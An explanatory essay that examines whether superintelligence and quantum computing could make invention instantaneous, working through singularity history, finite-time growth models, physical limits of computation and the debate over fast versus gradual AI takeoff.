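# Could Superintelligence and Quantum Computing Make Technological Discovery Instantaneous?

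## The claim and the steps it depends on

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which machines begin to improve themselves and technology then advances faster than people can predict or control. Some futurists hold a strong version of the idea, in which invention will take almost no time once a superintelligence exists and has new kinds of computer to run on, mainly quantum computers. A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including research. Quantum computers calculate with the quantum states of things such as atoms or superconducting circuits, and can solve certain problems in far fewer steps than an ordinary computer.

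Advocates put this claim with varying force, and none of the three quoted here states all of it. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that all the previous rules of human life would disappear, "perhaps in the blink of an eye". Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, wrote that most of the limits which the mathematics of computation places on intelligent machines vanish with a switch to "different paradigms of computation such as quantum computing". *The Compute Singularity and Quantum Computing’s Inevitable Role*, a 2026 article on the trade news site Quantum Zeitgeist, ends with the sentence "The compute singularity will be at least partially quantum". The idea that discovery becomes instantaneous comes from combining the speed Vinge described with Yampolskiy's suggestion that quantum computing would remove most of the usual limits.

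### From an ultraintelligent machine to a quantum singularity

The word "singularity" entered this discussion through the mathematician John von Neumann. In 1958, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and an approaching singularity in history, beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Vinge thought von Neumann was still thinking of normal progress, with no superhuman intellect behind it.

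In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) predicted that "ultraintelligent" machines would design all later ones. In a passage that Vinge quotes, Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", so long as it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

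Later writers gave the parts of this argument firmer definitions. Good's machine is close to what Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, called a superintelligence: an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, scientific creativity and social skills among them. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community, which can do things that no individual can but are not intellects. (Nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.)

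The loop in the argument is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of that research. Yampolskiy counts engineering a faster type of memory as recursive self-improvement, but not buying more memory, which improves a system's performance without making it better at improving itself. An intelligence explosion is a large speed-up of AI progress driven by this loop. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, described it as a rapid increase to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems creates more intelligent ones. Neither definition requires the growth to reach infinity.

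Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, estimated when the explosion would come and how fast it would go. He based the date on the steady improvement of ordinary computer hardware, and said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based the speed on an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt at the speed of natural selection, which has to try everything out in the world. People can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. In Vinge's view, machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would open a period as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals.

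Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, did more than anyone to popularise the idea, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). In both books, he forecast human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045. He expressed the feedback between knowledge and computing power as a growth equation and tied the resulting curve to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

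That tie helps explain why quantum computers became part of the claim. Chip makers have been running out of room to shrink transistors. Quantum computers then attracted interest as successors that could keep computing power growing exponentially, according to *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence* (Grabowska and Gunia, 2024). The paper, which rejects the claim, traces the link between quantum computing and superintelligence from Bostrom in 1998 through the AI researcher Ben Goertzel in 2013 to Yampolskiy and others.

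The original works make more cautious claims about quantum computing than this lineage suggests. Bostrom bases his forecast on Moore's law and estimates of the brain's processing power. In a note, he adds that in the longer term "we also have to consider molecular nanotechnology and maybe quantum computing". Goertzel's essay also qualifies quantum computing with "maybe" and lists it with genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. In the essay, the technology that sets off the change is artificial general intelligence, software that copes intelligently with situations nobody prepared it for. Grabowska and Gunia also count a 2019 article by A. Miller in the *Journal of Big Data* and a 2023 work by Baaquie and Kwek among the predictions of a singularity that quantum computers would accelerate.

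Yampolskiy goes much further, in reply to a sceptic. Walsh's *The Singularity May Never Be Near* had argued that even exponential gains in computer performance are not enough to solve problems whose number of steps grows faster than exponentially with their size. No gain in performance makes an undecidable problem (one that no program can settle in every case) decidable. Walsh allowed an exception for machines "beyond our traditional models of computation". Yampolskiy built on that exception, arguing that quantum computing, and perhaps some undiscovered form of hypercomputation (computing what no ordinary computer could, however long it ran), would avoid most of the limits, though undecidable problems would stay undecidable.

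Yampolskiy gives no example of a problem that a quantum computer would free in this way. In the same paper, he quotes his earlier judgement that physics limits quantum hardware too, and that no future kind of hardware will overcome those limits. The two claims can both be true, since the first concerns the number of steps in a calculation and the second concerns the speed and energy of each step. Invention could be literally instantaneous only if neither limit applied.

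Quantum Zeitgeist joins the two halves of the claim into a loop in which AI finds better materials for quantum devices, those materials make quantum computers more capable, and those computers train more powerful AI. The site gives examples of the first step, such as Google's GNoME system, which it credits with identifying 2.2 million stable crystal structures, and machine-learning methods from Yale and Emory that recognise complex quantum phases of matter in minutes instead of months. It gives no examples of quantum computers training more powerful AI, the step that would close the loop.

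In 2026, several leaders of AI companies said that the singularity had begun. Elon Musk called 2026 "the year of the Singularity". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July that "we are now in the singularity", and in October Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told the International Monetary Fund that it had started that year. They were using the word in a weaker sense than Vinge did. Altman described a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point, whereas Vinge meant the point at which existing models of the future must be discarded. Quantum Zeitgeist reports that Musk was responding to engineers who marvelled that AI tools now compress years of work into weeks. This large gain came from ordinary computers.

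The abilities of AI systems at the end of 2026 give such statements some substance. The best systems plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision, alone or in large teams. They often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or longer, they write most of the code at the companies that build them, and they have proved famous conjectures in mathematics. They also do a growing share of AI research, so the loop that Good imagined has partly started. No public system yet meets Bostrom's definition, which requires outperforming the best people in practically every field.

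### What "instantaneous" could mean

Talk of instant technology conflates discovery, invention and deployment, which take different lengths of time. Discovery is finding out a fact about the world or in mathematics. Invention is producing a device, substance or method that works. Deployment is making the invention in quantity and putting it to use. For nuclear power, these steps were years apart. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the chemical evidence that uranium nuclei split. Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor four years later, after a long effort to obtain graphite and uranium that were pure enough. Soviet engineers first fed electricity from a nuclear power station into a grid in 1954. Faster thinking might have shortened each interval, though surely not by the same factor.

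"Instantaneous" itself has at least three readings.

- *Strict reading:* the time between inventions has no lower limit.
- *Practical reading:* major inventions arrive within hours or days of being wanted.
- *Modest reading:* decades of technological progress fit into years.

Few advocates commit to the strict reading. As Walsh points out, many argue only for exponential growth, and a quantity that grows exponentially has a finite value and growth rate at every date.

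Vinge is harder to classify. His essay mentions, with apparent sympathy, a story by the novelist Greg Bear in which the major changes take a matter of hours, which fits the practical reading. In the same paragraph, Vinge predicts that developments people had expected in "a million years", if ever, will probably come within the next century. Taken literally, this fits the practical reading too, because fitting a million years into a hundred is a speed-up of 10,000, which would shorten a ten-year research project to less than nine hours. However, the numbers may be only a figure of speech.

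The modest reading, that decades of progress could be compressed into years, requires a speed-up of only about ten times. Evidence that AI makes research ten times faster would be remarkable, but Vinge's century would require a speed-up a thousand times greater.

### The argument in four premises

Advocates seldom set the argument out step by step. In its full form it needs something like the following.

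1. AI research feeds on itself ever faster. Each generation of AI systems produces a better one, in less time than the last generation took.
2. Quantum computers remove the limits of ordinary computing, so no calculation that an invention depends on takes too long.
3. Invention waits only for thought and computation.
4. Nothing in nature is too complex for a superintelligence to model or design.

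Conclusion: once a superintelligence has quantum computers to run on, invention takes almost no time.

The first premise extends Good's argument that machines would design better machines, which does not by itself imply that they would do so at a rising pace. Chalmers's original analysis of the singularity, as Yampolskiy summarises it, fills part of this gap with a "proportionality thesis", under which an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next generation of AI. If improvements get harder to find faster than the designers get better at finding them, the thesis fails and the self-improvement loop weakens.

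Yampolskiy comes closest to asserting the second premise. The Quantum Zeitgeist article is more cautious on this point than its headline. It says that ordinary computers are expected to remain essential for the vast majority of tasks and that current quantum machines are noisy, error-prone and small.

Advocates mostly leave the third premise unstated. Vinge's analogy with evolution relies on it, because thinking is faster than natural selection only where a simulation can replace a trial in the world. Good's phrase about the last invention can seem to imply the premise too, but the phrase concerns only who will do the inventing, not how long each of the machine's inventions would take.

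The fourth premise denies what Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves called the "complexity brake". In the passage Walsh quotes, they argued that as people study natural systems more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge and their theories become more complicated. A related objection draws on ecology. The parts of a living system depend on one another, so changing one affects others in ways that are hard to foresee, and critics doubt that engineers can reproduce this complexity. Quantum Zeitgeist has a reply of sorts, taken from the physicist Richard Feynman, that nature is quantum mechanical, so a machine that simulates it should be too. Feynman was talking about physical systems such as collections of interacting particles, and a wetland may be hard to model for other reasons as well.

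A false premise matters more for some readings of the claim than for others. The strict reading is false if there is even one bottleneck, a step that does not get faster when the others do and so limits the speed of the whole. If an invention needs a chemical reaction that lasts an hour, it takes at least an hour, however intelligent the inventor is. The practical reading allows for that hour but not for a two-year clinical trial, so it requires the third premise to be very nearly true for every major kind of invention. The modest reading could be true even without quantum computers, provided that automated research is productive enough and that the slow steps can overlap or shrink to a fraction of their present length.

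## What growth to infinity in a finite time would require

The strict reading, under which the time between inventions has no lower limit, can be tested mathematically more directly than the other two readings. The usual model is a finite-time singularity, in which a quantity passes every finite level before some fixed date, which exponential growth never does.

### Growth equations

Let A be the capability of AI systems, measured on some scale. Models of recursive self-improvement often start from one equation:

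dA/dt = kA^p

The left side is the speed at which A rises. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the growth exponent p determines how strongly present capability speeds up further improvement. Doubling A doubles the speed of improvement if p = 1 and quadruples it if p = 2.

Suppose A starts at 1. If p is below 1, A grows more slowly than an exponential: in a straight line when p = 0, and roughly as the square of time when p = ½. At p = 1, growth is exponential, A = e^(kt). When p is above 1, the solution is

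A = [1 − (p − 1)kt]^(−1/(p − 1))

The expression in square brackets falls to zero at t = 1/((p − 1)k), and A grows without limit as t approaches that value. The table below sets k to 1, so exponential growth multiplies A by about 2.7 in each unit of time.

| p | A at t = 0.9 | A at t = 5 | A at t = 9 | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 12 | 30 | none |
| 1 | 2.5 | 148 | about 8,100 | none |
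| 1.1 | 2.6 | 1,024 | 10 billion | at t = 10 |
| 2 | 10 | – | – | at t = 1 |

The roboticist Hans Moravec was surprised that an exponent of 2 was enough to produce a singularity. He then showed in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) that any exponent p even slightly above 1 produces one. The singularity occurs later when p is closer to 1, and for p = 1.01 it occurs at t = 100.

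This makes the equation awkward to use for prediction. At t = 0.9, the curves for p = 1 and p = 1.1 differ by about five per cent, but only the second reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that present measurements of AI capability are far too rough to tell which kind of growth a real process follows.

Fairly modest assumptions can produce an exponent p above 1. In the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model, ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, which by itself keeps p below 1. But if the researchers are AI programs, making them more efficient also lets the same computers run more of them. Ord shows that p then exceeds 1 whenever the extra researchers speed up progress more than the growing difficulty of research slows it, and whether they do is an empirical question.

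### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, attached numbers to the loop eight years before Vinge's essay. Ord retells the idea in a simplified form. AI systems take over the research that keeps computers improving, so each doubling of computer speed also doubles the speed of the researchers, and the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the total time for all of them is

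2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The sum is finite because each doubling takes half of the time left before year 4. After ten doublings, computers are 1,024 times faster and about a day and a half remains. The eleventh doubling takes 17 hours and the twenty-first takes a minute. The thirty-first takes about six hundredths of a second, and in that time the AI systems would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips. Computer speed in this example follows the curve 4/(4 − t), which solves the growth equation with p = 2 and k = ¼.

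The original version, Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), imagines a community of human and artificial computer scientists. The cost of computing halves every four years if the community stays at its starting size, and falls proportionally faster as the community grows. The community grows because people spend money on more AI. These assumptions make its growth rate depend on the square of its size. Solomonoff estimated that its size would reach infinity about 4.6, 11 or 21.5 years after the start, depending on annual spending. The slowest case has a hundredth of the spending of the fastest but takes less than five times as long.

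He did not take the infinity literally. An infinity in science, he wrote, usually means that the equations stop being valid as it approaches, and he singled out the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. He still thought the scientific community would very likely grow a hundredfold within the 11 years of the middle case. He compared the effect to receiving all the past century's advances, including relativity, aeroplanes, fission power, lasers and computers, in a single year. A hundredfold speed-up would cut a ten-year research project to about five weeks, which is much faster than the modest reading requires but not fast enough for the practical one.

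Moravec doubted a different assumption. In Moravec (1999), *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers, and a singularity follows once computers produce the knowledge. He called the multiplying effect "surely too optimistic", because a new discovery often makes older ones obsolete instead of adding to their effect. But the model still produced a singularity when total computing power grew only as the square of knowledge. Growth became exponential only when computing power was proportional to knowledge.

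Random fluctuations can delay the singularity that a growth model predicts. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) sets human engineers at 100 times the level of AI and has AI double every 18 months, in line with processor performance. AI then catches up with the engineers after about ten years and goes to infinity roughly two years later. Kendiukhov offers these dates only as an illustration, and the simulations with random fluctuations are more informative. In one set, a singularity due in period 25 arrived anywhere between periods 25 and 200, and in some runs it did not arrive within the 200 periods simulated.

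Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes A will really reach infinity. Defenders of these models usually argue that a curve heading for infinity may fit the facts better than an exponential for a while, before growth follows some other pattern. That defence is reasonable, but it gives up the claim that A literally becomes infinite in a finite time.

### Kurzweil's equation

Growth can also be faster than exponential without ending in a singularity. Kurzweil, of all people, preferred an equation of this kind:

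dA/dt = kA log A

Ord describes a situation in which the equation might hold. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of A because researchers in a larger community can each borrow a little more from the others. Total progress is then A times log A. Kurzweil justified the equation by dividing progress into the same two factors.

In the solution, the logarithm of A grows exponentially, so A is finite at every date. If A starts at 10 and its logarithm doubles every year, A is 100 after one year, 10,000 after two and 100 million after three. The number of zeros doubles each year, so after ten years A is a 1 followed by 1,024 zeros.

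This equation differs from the one with p = 2 in the total time A needs to climb through every level. For a general equation dA/dt = f(A), the time to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level upwards. With f(A) = A², A passes through the higher levels so quickly that the integral is finite. With f(A) = A log A, the total time grows like the logarithm of the logarithm of A, extremely slowly but without limit. However, Moravec found that squaring the logarithm is enough to bring the singularity back.

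Kurzweil had physical reasons for his preference. He thought it was hard to explain how infinite knowledge could come from a finite world. The blog post *singularity as phase transition* (2011) notes that an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* derives growth towards infinity and then dismisses it for much the same reason. In the book's epilogue, Kurzweil asks whether the singularity will "happen in an instant" and answers that no measurable quantity becomes infinite. He puts the capacity of the universe at about 10^90 calculations a second. He allows one exception, for a civilisation able to create and colonise other universes, which might exceed any finite level. So Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of the singularity, does not defend the strict reading, at least for a civilisation confined to one universe.

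### Improvement comes in rounds

All these equations treat improvement as continuous, as if a slightly better AI system immediately began to produce a slightly better successor. Ord objects that each round of real feedback takes time. When a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the howl builds up in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound has to cross the gap before it can be amplified again. Listeners hardly notice steps that short. In AI research, one round can take months or years. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

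If every round takes the same time, no singularity is possible, however large the gains, because only finitely many rounds fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. Suppose each round adds A² to A. The continuous equation with p = 2 reaches infinity in a finite time, but the version in rounds grows only as a double exponential, like Kurzweil's. The same argument applies if the rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

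Ord then lets the generation time vary and proves a theorem. Write T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on for the lengths of successive rounds, and ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ and so on for the gains made in them. A has a finite-time singularity if and only if

- the sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and
- the sum ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows past every limit.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, and because each gain is finite, so is their total. If the gains add up to something finite, A stays below a ceiling even after infinitely many rounds. If the generation times have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite one, infinitely many rounds finish before a fixed date, and A passes every level by then.

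Exceeding one condition does not make up for failing the other. If the rounds last 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year, ¼ year and so on, their lengths shrink towards zero, but the total time has no limit (a million rounds take about 14 years). Ord shows that this schedule produces no singularity even when every round multiplies A by 2^A. He does get a singularity when he shortens the nth round very slightly, from 1/n to 1/n^1.01, even though he also cuts its gain to 1/n.

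The first of these schedules also shows that the strict reading does not quite require a singularity. Its rounds eventually become shorter than any given length, although A is finite on every date. The strict reading fails, however, if rounds have a minimum length.

Much writing about fast AI progress uses doubling time instead of generation time, but doubling time can shrink rapidly while generation time stays the same. Doubling time is the generation time divided by the number of doublings achieved in that round. Suppose a laboratory releases one new system a year, and the systems improve on their predecessors by factors of 2, 4, 16, 256 and so on. The doubling time is a year in the first round, six months in the second, three months in the third and only 17 hours by the tenth. No singularity can occur, because a new system still arrives only once a year, but a chart of doubling times would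 look like the approach to one. For that reason, Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

Ord grants that some loops have no clear generations. Companies improve their data, code and chips in parallel, and a small gain in one can be useful long before the next big model is ready. But Ord shows that a continuous model with a delay behaves in much the same way as one with generations. Suppose the speed of improvement depends on the AI that existed a fixed time ago, say one month. Throughout the coming month, that speed depends only on capabilities that AI systems have already reached. Those are all finite, so A is still finite at the end of the month, and the same argument applies to every later month. As with rounds, a singularity requires the delay to shrink towards zero, and fast enough.

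A measure of capability could also become infinite without making inventions arrive any sooner. The average time a system works between mistakes, for example, becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes, even though its share of correct answers has only risen to 100 per cent. Ord gives a similar warning about the time horizon published by the AI evaluation group METR, which rates systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. It could in principle go to infinity on a fairly narrow set of tasks while other abilities stayed well below human level.

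### One generation a day

Suppose the first round of improvement takes one year and each later round takes half as long as the one before it, but no round can take less than a day. Without this floor, infinitely many rounds would be finished by the end of the second year. With it, the rounds take 365 days, 183 days, 91 days and so on, down to about a day and a half for the ninth. These nine rounds take 729 days in total, a little under two years. The tenth would take 17 hours without the floor, so it takes a full day instead, as does every round after it.

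The strict reading fails here, at least for new AI systems, because they never arrive less than a day apart. Each system might produce many other inventions in a day, but only at a finite rate, because its capability is finite. The practical reading may still hold, since a new generation every day would satisfy it for AI itself.

The growth of A then depends heavily on how much each generation adds. If each is ten per cent better than the last, A slightly more than doubles in the first two years and grows by a factor of about 10^15 in the third. If each is one per cent better, A grows by a factor of about 38 in the third year. If each adds only a fixed amount, A rises in a straight line.

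Ord thinks a fixed percentage gain per round is plausible, which would give an intelligence explosion several phases. Progress would start with the exponential growth that human researchers produce. The growth rate would then rise as AI took over the work and the rounds got shorter. Once the generation time reached its minimum, growth would be exponential again, but at a much higher rate, until it leveled off as A neared some ceiling. The kind of chip, the learning method or the available training data might set that ceiling, which could be well below the highest intelligence possible in principle.

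Ord doubts that the process would get that far. According to Wiblin (2026), who interviewed him in July, he thinks recursive self-improvement probably will not set off an intelligence explosion. But he also warns against taking comfort from the mathematics, because even a steady tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, could be dangerous. Such a speed-up would also be enough for the modest reading, and nothing in the theorem counts against it.

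### What sets the floor

Improvement loops run at different speeds. An AI system can redesign its own scaffold, the software that supplies it with tools and instructions, in seconds. Designing a better way to train the underlying model takes months. Designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method that prints the most advanced chips, could take decades. Ord, who gives these examples, expects the fast loops to stop producing improvements quickly if the slow ones make no progress. For example, a system that keeps rewriting its scaffold around an unchanged model will probably find some improvements and then run out.

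For software, the time needed for training runs is the most obvious floor on the length of each round of improvement. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered AI systems that make their successors quicker to train, so that each round is shorter than the last. Even they do not suggest that training times could keep shrinking for ever, and Ord expects them to settle at some minimum. A floor of one day looks optimistic for any loop that includes training a leading model from scratch.

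Solomonoff's loop includes chip manufacturing, which is slower still. A faster chip design is useless until a factory can make it, and a new manufacturing method may need new machines and materials, which take time to build and obtain. A loop that depends on laboratory experiments must also wait for their results.

The speed of light sets another minimum on training time, because each training step starts from the result of the last one. Light needs about 3.3 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres. If a run has a million steps and each step sends its results across that distance once, the signals alone take almost an hour. Inside a hall 100 metres long, the same million trips take a third of a second. Signal delay could matter for computers spread over a continent, but it does not stop a compact computer from finishing a round within a day.

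### The limits of matter

Physics also limits how fast any computer can calculate, whatever it is made of. In the 1960s, Hans Bremermann proposed a limit of about 10^50 bits a second for each kilogram of matter. Critics objected, among other things, that he had misinterpreted the uncertainty relation between energy and time.

Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, gave the idea a sounder basis. A computer has to move from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it, which in quantum mechanics means that the overlap between the two states is zero. They proved that a system with average energy E, counted from its lowest possible energy, needs at least the time

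t = h/4E

where h is Planck's constant. The proof begins by splitting the state into parts with definite energies. Each part oscillates at a rate proportional to its energy, and the overlap with the starting state is a weighted average of these oscillations. Margolus and Levitin then apply the inequality cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x), which holds for every x from zero upwards, to each part. When they add up the parts and set the overlap to zero, the sine terms drop out, and what remains is 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h. So t cannot be less than h/4E. For a long sequence of different states, the minimum is twice as long, which works out at about 3 × 10^33 operations a second for each joule of energy.

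This bound also applies to quantum computers, since it is a theorem about quantum systems. According to *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025), they already reach it if one counts only the energy that drives their logic gates. They would need more energy to take each step faster.

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd calculated how fast a computer could run if all of its mass were available as energy. His "ultimate laptop" has a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. By E = mc², it has about 9 × 10^16 joules, enough for about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. Dividing the work among many processors does not raise the total, because each processor then has less energy and runs more slowly.

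The memory of this laptop would resemble a plasma at about a billion degrees. To avoid overheating, it could make no more than one error in 10 billion operations, and even then it would have to absorb and shed about 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the Sun's power output. Lloyd also considered a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus, which could perform about 10^40 operations a second.

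However, energy may not be the right thing to count. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes a quantum system that carries out a calculation of any length in about the minimum time that a single bit needs to flip. It does this by spreading its internal clock over many steps at once, so the whole system passes through only a few distinguishable states while still performing every step in the right order. Jordan concludes that energy alone does not cap the speed of computation. A cap also requires limits on how densely a machine can pack information and how fast signals can travel. Lloyd's figure is therefore less final than its precision suggests, though a machine of finite size probably still has a top speed, because physicists have good reasons to accept those additional limits.

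A finite top speed rules out the strict reading for any machine of finite size, but it has almost no bearing on the practical reading because the limit is so far away. Lloyd estimated that computers would need 250 years to reach it if they kept improving at the pace of Moore's law, which he thought highly unlikely. A training run of 10^27 operations, larger than most that companies carry out today, would take a day on a computer that performed about 10^22 operations a second. Lloyd's kilogram of ordinary matter could in principle work about 10^18 times faster.

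## Whether progress would jump at a threshold or speed up gradually

Physics allows computers vastly faster than today's, but it does not determine whether AI would approach those limits suddenly or gradually. Some writers expect a sudden leap once AI systems can improve themselves. Others expect the effects of self-improvement to build up over years, across many AI systems that are each somewhat better than the last. Either path could make discovery instantaneous in the practical sense, with major inventions arriving within hours or days, but a leap would give almost no warning.

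### Fast, accelerating and discontinuous progress

Progress is fast when the growth rate (the percentage gained each year) is high, and it accelerates when that rate rises. A quantity that doubles every month grows fast without accelerating. If its doubling time instead fell from eight years to four and then to two, its growth would be accelerating but still fairly slow. A discontinuity is a jump far off the previous trend. If computers had doubled in speed every two years for decades and then became 32 times faster in a week, that would be a discontinuity equal to ten years of progress at the old pace.

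Smooth progress can look like a jump to anyone who checks it rarely. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) cites a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Growth is continuous throughout. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, where height changes little from one millimetre to the next but the slope is still very steep. The post describes Tom Davidson's forecast that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

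Much of the literature uses "takeoff" to mean the whole transition from AI having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. AI Impacts lists Bostrom's categories of takeoff as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries). These categories are based only on duration, so a moderate takeoff could be smooth or contain a jump.

### Which premise carries the explosion

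In 2010, Chalmers broke the argument for an intelligence explosion into three premises.

1. *Equivalence:* within centuries, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. *Extension:* within decades of that, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
3. *Amplification:* within further decades, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

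Each premise allows for "defeaters" such as a war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban.

Chalmers supports the equivalence premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, and that engineers should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. The extension premise requires a method of building AI that people can easily improve. A better learning algorithm might make an AI more intelligent, whereas a more accurate brain simulation would not. Both premises are easier to accept now than in 2010, when Chalmers would have been surprised by human-level AI within three decades.

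An intelligence explosion depends on amplification, in which each system designs a more intelligent successor. Amplification in turn depends on the proportionality thesis, that more intelligence brings proportionately more ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis holds and the first superhuman system is 10 per cent more intelligent than its makers, it can build a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and 49 such steps multiply intelligence by more than 100. But if the gains halve with each generation, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, intelligence levels off at about 21 per cent above the starting point.

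Chalmers defends the thesis by arguing that Alan Turing's design ability was not so far above the average person's, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that a single case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries remained, cannot show that returns stay high through many generations. The example also doesn't separate intelligence from design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but could not have designed a computer.

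Both criticisms seem right to methodical readers of the example, though Chalmers only needs the thesis to hold for one type of system, over enough generations to reach superintelligence. That is still 49 steps in the case above, and the Turing example covers one.

Even if the proportionality thesis is true, progress would not jump, since the 49 steps would take 49 years at one step a year. Chalmers gets a faster result by adding that the new systems will run on much faster hardware than brains. If intelligence stalls, he relies instead on the systems' speed and numbers. In his 2012 reply to commentators, he imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years.

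Chalmers lists another obstacle that matters especially for invention. AI systems might get explosively better at programming, with each gain helping to produce the next, without getting equally better at solving scientific problems.

### The case for a jump

The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats the same issue as one of returns on investment, meaning how much thinking ability an AI system gains by using what it has to improve itself. He illustrates it with Fermi's first reactor, where each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerged late, from the decay of fission products. If the immediate neutrons alone had been enough to reach 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

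In AI research, the late neutrons correspond to gains that need a new chip factory, and the immediate ones to gains from rewriting software or renting more computers. Yudkowsky's explosion begins when the quick gains can sustain the process by themselves. A small improvement in the underlying system could then drastically change its growth, as a slightly higher neutron count would have in Chicago. He does not offer the reactor as evidence that AI will behave this way.

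Yudkowsky's evidence comes mainly from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so greater intelligence apparently did not become exponentially harder to evolve. He calls this summary incredibly oversimplified. People have never been able to use the gains from agriculture, science or computing to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons. An AI system could make the equivalent improvements to itself, so human economic history may be a poor guide to its growth.

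The comparison with apes suggests a threshold more directly. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that the neuron count roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. The first increase produced a cleverer animal, but the second led to language, mathematics and spacecraft. Yudkowsky thinks AI could develop in the same way, with many increases in size bringing modest gains before one brings a transformative one. He also cites inventions, such as the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the atomic bomb, that depended more on a missing idea than on enlarging an existing machine.

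### The case for weaker versions first

In a 2008 blog debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson argued that AI would change the world as industry did, through many inventions by many people. Yudkowsky calls this view "intelligence combustion". In this view, no single AI system contributes more than a tiny share of all progress in computing, so growth speeds up gradually as AI takes over more of the world's work.

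Even a gradual speed-up could be fast. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) reports Hanson's estimates that the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after farming began, and every 15 years in the industrial era. Hanson has predicted that machine intelligence could cut the doubling time to between a month and a year.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, later argued the gradualist side and made a prediction that events could refute. He predicts that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now grows by just under 3 per cent a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. His prediction implies several years of growth near 19 per cent before any year of 100 per cent. He reasons that people who can build a powerful machine could usually have built a slightly worse one earlier, so AI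 that is mediocre at improving itself should arrive before AI that is great at it. He still gave a fast takeoff a chance of about one in three.

Christiano answers the ape comparison by arguing that evolution was never selecting for science or technology. Chimpanzees may have been a few simple changes away from being much better at both, but those changes would not have helped them survive. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department, then opens one and suddenly sells far more. AI companies constantly look for useful abilities, so they should seldom miss such easy gains. Yudkowsky replied that humans were not selected for building nuclear plants either, yet brains shaped by making hand-axes and outwitting neighbours turned out to be general enough to do it.

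Christiano has the stronger argument in this exchange, in that a process aimed at useful ability should produce fewer surprises than one aimed at survival. But companies can only make the easy gains they know about, and his rule does not exclude a jump when someone finds a missing idea.

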